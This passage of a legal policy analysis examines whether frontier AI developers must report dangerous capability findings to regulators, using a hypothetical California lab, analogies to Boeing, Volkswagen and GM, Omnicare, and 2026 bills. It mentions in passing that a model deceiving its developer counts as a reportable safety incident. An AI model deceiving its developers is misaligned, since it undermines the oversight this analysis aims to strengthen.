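| Do not lie | Volkswagen's false emissions applications | Yes. Section 1001 covers material lies to federal officials, and state AI laws cover false statements about catastrophic risk |
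| Do not mislead by omission | Cruise's crash report | Partly. State AI laws ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the EU can fine a developer for misleading answers |
| Correct earlier statements when the product changes | Boeing's outdated description of MCAS | Mostly not. A developer must publish new information when it releases a substantially modified model |
| Tell the office that decides | Boeing's silence toward the FAA's training group | No |
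| Report known hazards by a deadline | General Motors' ignition switch | Partly. Deadlines cover incidents, not test results |
| Do not give testers a different product | Volkswagen's defeat devices | No specific ban, but lying to federal testers about the product is a crime |
| Keep records | Volkswagen's deleted files | Partly. The rules mainly cover finished documents |
| Do not punish people who speak up | Hyundai's firing of Kim Gwang-ho | Partly. California protects safety staff best |

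Most of the binding rules govern what a developer chooses to say, and few require it to volunteer information, which Boeing and General Motors failed to do.

### A worked example

This hypothetical example involves a California lab with several billion dollars in annual revenue. Under the lab's published framework, a model that scores 50 or more out of 100 on a biology test might be able to give expert-level help with a pathogen. The example is set in 2027, and Congress has passed no new AI law.

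| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1 | The lab briefs federal testers under the voluntary review program. It reports that its best model, Version 1, scored 22 |
| March 15 | The lab's evaluators test Version 2, which scores 61 |
| March 22 | Staff start using Version 2 for research and coding |
| March 31 | The lab sends California its quarterly summary of internal-use risk, which does not mention Version 2 |
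| April 12 | The lab's safety committee concludes that Version 2 has crossed the warning level |
| May 3 | A Commerce Department official preparing advice on export controls asks whether 22 is still the lab's best score |
| June 30 | The lab's next quarterly summary covers Version 2 |
| August 16 | The lab gives federal testers a copy of Version 2 |
| September 15 | The lab releases Version 2 |

#### What present law requires

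The lab told the truth on February 1. The score of 61 is not a critical safety incident, because Version 2 has hurt nobody and has not deceived its developer. No state's reporting deadline therefore starts. The California Legislature also defined "deploy" as giving a model to a third party, so the lab can use Version 2 internally without publishing anything.

The lab's own framework might have delayed its internal use of the model. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires a framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". If the lab promised in that framework to get its committee's approval first, it broke the law by starting three weeks before the committee's decision. If its promise was vaguer, it probably did not.

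California learns about Version 2 on June 30, 107 days after the test. The lab can defend leaving it out of the March summary by saying that nobody had yet assessed the risk of using it internally. New York and Illinois receive similar summaries. In Illinois, the state agency must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

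This information may not reach the federal testers, because California's sharing provision does not mention internal-use summaries. The office that received the February briefing may still think the lab's best model scored 22.

If no official had asked about the score, the lab would have had no clear legal duty to correct its briefing. Boeing's pilots were responsible for keeping FAA staff informed, and they had MCAS removed from the FAA's report. A lab that stays quiet in a voluntary program has no such responsibility and has not had anything removed from a regulator's report.

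The question on May 3 changes the lab's position, and its answer matters a great deal.

- **"Yes, 22 is still our best score."** This is a lie, and probably a felony under Section 1001.
- **"Version 1 still scores 22."** This is true but misleading. A jury might find it false in context, since the official asked about the lab's best score. California could also seek a penalty, because SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones. If two employees agreed on the wording to keep officials from learning about Version 2, prosecutors could charge them with conspiracy to defraud the United States.
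- **"We can't discuss newer models."** This is lawful, and it warns the official that a newer model may exist.

In August the lab gives the testers a version of its model that refuses most biology questions, although its own staff use one that answers them. No law requires the lab to hand over the unrestricted version, but it would commit a crime if it knowingly told the testers that the two were the same. Even if the lab said nothing, the test results would falsely reassure officials, as Volkswagen's laboratory results did.

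The lab automatically deletes raw test transcripts after 90 days, so the March 15 transcripts will be deleted on June 13, before California officials learn about Version 2. Routine deletion is probably lawful. But an employee who saw the May 3 question and let the deletion go ahead to keep officials from checking the answer might violate Section 1519, the law against destroying records to obstruct a federal agency. Illinois requires developers to keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, as Levi and colleagues explain, but that requirement does not cover raw test transcripts.

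SB 53 would protect an evaluator who reported the result to the state attorney general or a federal authority, if she reasonably believed it revealed a danger the law covers. If the lab fired her, the burden of proof would be the same as in an aviation whistleblower case. If she used the lab's anonymous internal channel instead, the lab would have to share her report with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, which would make it harder for them to claim they had not known.

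#### What a five-day rule would change

A rule like the carmakers' would tell the government about Version 2 months earlier. How much earlier depends on what starts the clock.

| Rule | Clock starts | Government learns by |
|---|---|---|
| California's present law | When the lab assesses internal-use risk | June 30, in the next quarterly summary |
| Five working days from the company's decision, as for carmakers | April 12 | April 19 |
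| Five working days from any employee's knowledge, closer to the medical-device rule | March 15 | March 22 |

A reporting duty like the carmakers' would let a lab delay its report by delaying its committee's decision, as GM did for months with its ignition switch. Starting the deadline from the test result would work better for AI models than for cars, because a test produces a score on a known date, while engineers may take years to connect scattered complaints to one faulty part. A government office would have to choose the tests, update them and set the score that requires a report, because a lab that set its own level could raise it to avoid reporting.

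A five-day rule would also name the office that must receive the report, and that report would replace the outdated February figure. The rule would make deliberate silence a possible federal crime, as the carmakers' rule did for GM.

### When an opinion misleads

Whether a model is safe enough to use is a judgment, not a fact like a score of 61. The leading US ruling on misleading opinions is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing-home residents, wrote in the filing for its public share offering that "we believe" its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes a company liable for misleading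 statements in such a filing even if it did not mean to deceive.

The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A chief executive who says "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution available" has told the truth if she believes it, even if a competitor launched a sharper TV a month earlier. But a company can still be liable for an opinion if:

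- the speaker does not actually hold it;
- it contains a false fact, for example that the TVs are the sharpest "because we use a patented technology" that the company does not use; or
- it leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

The Court's example of a missing basis was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or after ignoring its lawyers' advice. A company does not have to mention every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer objected, leaving out the objection would not make its statement misleading, even if the junior lawyer proved right.

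We can apply the same reasoning to the invented lab. Suppose it tells officials, "We believe Version 2 poses a low risk of helping anyone make a biological weapon."

| What the lab leaves out | Would the opinion mislead under *Omnicare*'s reasoning? |
|---|---|
| One of seven evaluators disagreed | Probably not |
| Nobody had tested the model on biology | Probably yes |
| The head of biology testing and an outside expert both judged the risk high | Probably yes |
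| The executive who made the statement privately thought the risk high | Yes, and the statement is also false |

A precise statement carries more legal risk because it implies more investigation. The Court noted that "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a more careful check than "I believe we have enough supply". Likewise, a lab that estimates a risk at 0.3% implies that it has studied the risk more than a lab that calls it low.

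*Omnicare* interpreted a law on share offerings that expressly bans misleading omissions and does not require intent, so it does not directly govern what companies tell safety agencies. Section 1001 requires knowing and willful deception, so a lab with a sincere but poorly supported opinion would probably not violate it. But the Court also relied on older legal principles, under which an opinion implies more when the speaker has special knowledge that the listener cannot get, as a lab does when it briefs officials about an unreleased model.

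California's SB 53 comes closer to the *Omnicare* standard, because it excuses a misleading statement only if the statement was both reasonable and made in good faith. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in *Omnicare* that a person who offers an opinion implies only that they consider its basis adequate, so an honest speaker with an unreasonable basis should not be liable. However, a lab that sincerely believed Version 2 was safe but had never tested it on biology could violate SB 53.

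According to the Court, a company can avoid the problem by disclosing what an opinion rests on or making clear how tentative it is.

### Is a leader's private estimate a reportable fact?

If the lab's chief executive privately put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years at 20%, no present law would require the lab to report that number. SB 53's quarterly summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. That might include a written estimate by safety staff of the danger from using Version 2, but it would not include a chief executive's hunch about AI in general.

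A chief executive's private risk estimate matters legally once they discuss the risk with officials. The Supreme Court explained in *Omnicare* that every statement of opinion asserts at least one fact, that the speaker holds the opinion. A chief executive who told the Commerce Department "I think the risk is negligible" while privately believing otherwise would be misstating that fact. The statement would probably be material, since an official deciding whether to restrict a model could easily be influenced by its maker's real view. Prosecutors would need emails or witnesses to prove the private belief. The chief executive could lawfully decline to give an opinion.

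A duty to volunteer executives' risk estimates would probably do more harm than good. An agency would learn little from a number without reasons, and two executives with the same evidence might choose 2% and 20%. Leaders who had to report their fears would soon stop writing them down.

The case for reporting is much stronger when a company acts on an estimate. If it delays a training run or restricts its staff because of a forecast, officials need the forecast to understand the decision. A workable rule could cover written estimates that the company used in a safety decision, along with the evidence and the range of uncertainty. The range can matter as much as the number, as it did in Anthropic's estimate of its research speed.

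### Proposals for confidential reporting

The federal government briefly required developers to report capability findings. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop. The three states later adopted the same threshold, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring regular reports.

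Researchers had meanwhile proposed more permanent systems. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued for reporting safety information to trusted people in government and industry. Several leading developers had already promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, but those promises were voluntary.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a clearinghouse for evidence of abilities that could threaten public safety but might also help defend it. The clearinghouse would collect mandatory or voluntary reports from the people who discover these abilities and pass the important ones to "defenders", who would analyze them and respond. The aim was to give the government as much time as possible to prepare. The Federation of American Scientists proposed an incident-reporting hub that would also cover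 dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Congress has not made any such system mandatory. In December 2024, Republican senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill to create an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department (Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). It lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. A 2025 bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the government test models but contained no permanent channel for reporting incidents, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Daniel Ho of Stanford University said that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough", and urged lawmakers to add reporting of harmful events.

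Two House bills from 2026 come closer to a duty to report capability findings. One, Republican Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose which models are covered and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

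Developers would also have to update their reports as they learned more, which would partly serve as a duty of correction. Penalties could reach $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a separate offense, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. The hypothetical lab would have had to report Version 2 by March 22 if the department's thresholds covered that version's score.

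The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other representatives, grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft. It would require large developers to report catastrophic risk from their models, including from internal use, and would let state attorneys general opt in to receiving reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It shortened the draft's deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and three of its four kinds of reportable incident don't require any harm to have occurred, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill went to House committees on July 23 and was still pending there, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Like Moran's bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

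Anthropic has proposed a reporting duty for independent evaluators. Under a draft bill it circulated in Congress, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a lab and its models and would have to report an imminent risk of catastrophe within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A lab could not postpone that deadline by delaying a committee meeting. But labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A single high test score would probably not show that a catastrophe was imminent.

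### Objections to a reporting duty

#### Companies may stop testing

A duty to report bad results may discourage testing, because a company that never tests has no bad results to report. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this argument mathematically in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, each company can pay to learn how harmful its product is. Buyers know the average harm, but they cannot tell whether a silent company has tested its product. If disclosure is voluntary, companies announce good results and hide bad ones. Buyers treat silence as only a mildly bad sign, because some silent companies never tested.

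Suppose a product is equally likely to be mildly or seriously harmful, and half of all companies test. Profits are in millions of dollars.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 36 | 28 |
| Test, good result | 64 | 64 |
| Test, bad result | 16 | 28, because the company stays silent |
| Average profit with a test | 40 | 46 |
| Value of testing | 4 | 18 |

A test that costs $10 million is worth running only if the company can hide a bad result. In the model's notation, *h* is the harm and π(*h*) is the profit when buyers know it. Under mandatory disclosure, a test is worth E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]), which is the average profit with known harm minus the profit when buyers assume average harm. Under voluntary disclosure, it is worth

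∫₀ˢ [π(*h*) − π(*s*)] f(*h*) d*h*,

where *s* is the harm buyers expect from a silent company and f(*h*) is how likely each level of harm is. Only good results add to this value, because the company hides the others.

Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the tests that companies run, but it leads them to run fewer. Polinsky and Shavell showed that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple way to tell which is. The two rules work equally well under strict liability, where companies pay for all the harm their products cause, because buyers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about the risk.

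The model fits AI laboratories only partly. It assumes that bad news costs a company money because buyers hear it. A confidential report to an agency need not reduce sales, so the company's reluctance would depend on what the agency did with the report. The model also concerns harm to buyers, while most victims of an engineered pathogen would never have bought the AI system. Customers would have less reason to demand tests for that danger, and no company could compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic. Labs might therefore have too little reason to test under either rule.

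Polinsky and Shavell also point out that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly control how much companies test. In practice, regulators can require tests as well as reports, but a testing rule covers only what they think of. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. The objection that mandatory disclosure discourages testing is strongest against a law that requires reports but leaves testing largely to the company, which is roughly how SB 53 treats internal-use risk.

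#### Reports may spread dangerous information

A detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help a criminal or show a foreign intelligence service which model was worth stealing. This is a strong argument against publishing such findings but a weak one against reporting them confidentially to a regulator. A lab could report the score, the test and its own safeguards without including the model's answers.

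SB 53 already requires California's Office of Emergency Services to restrict internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to see them. Moran's bill would protect reports from public disclosure. A central collection of reports would still attract hackers, so it might be better for an agency to inspect the most sensitive transcripts at the lab than to keep copies. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the agency had acted on a warning.

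#### Findings are uncertain

A high score may mean that a model saw the questions during training, or that the test is easier than real laboratory work. A mistaken alarm could delay a useful product. But medical-device makers and nuclear plant operators already have to report possible hazards before they are certain. A lab could likewise report Version 2's score along with its doubts about the test.

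Early reporting can overwhelm an agency, but AI would produce far fewer reports than medical devices do. Only a handful of models have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

#### No agency licenses AI models

Boeing and Volkswagen deceived agencies that had to approve their products. US AI developers do not need a license to release a model, so critics can ask which regulatory decision a hidden test result would distort.

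A reporting duty does not depend on licensing. NHTSA does not approve new cars before they go on sale, yet carmakers must report defects to it. A reporting duty is arguably more important without licensing, because a drug company must submit its trial results to sell a drug, while an AI developer can release a model without showing its full results to any US agency. The federal government also makes decisions about particular models, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

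The objection works better as a warning to prosecutors. To convict a company of conspiracy to defraud the United States, they must identify a government function that it obstructed, and that is harder to do with a voluntary review than with an aircraft certification.

Congress may change that. In September 2026, senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. Under such a law, a lab that hid Version 2's score would be deceiving officials who could stop its release, which is much closer to what Boeing did.
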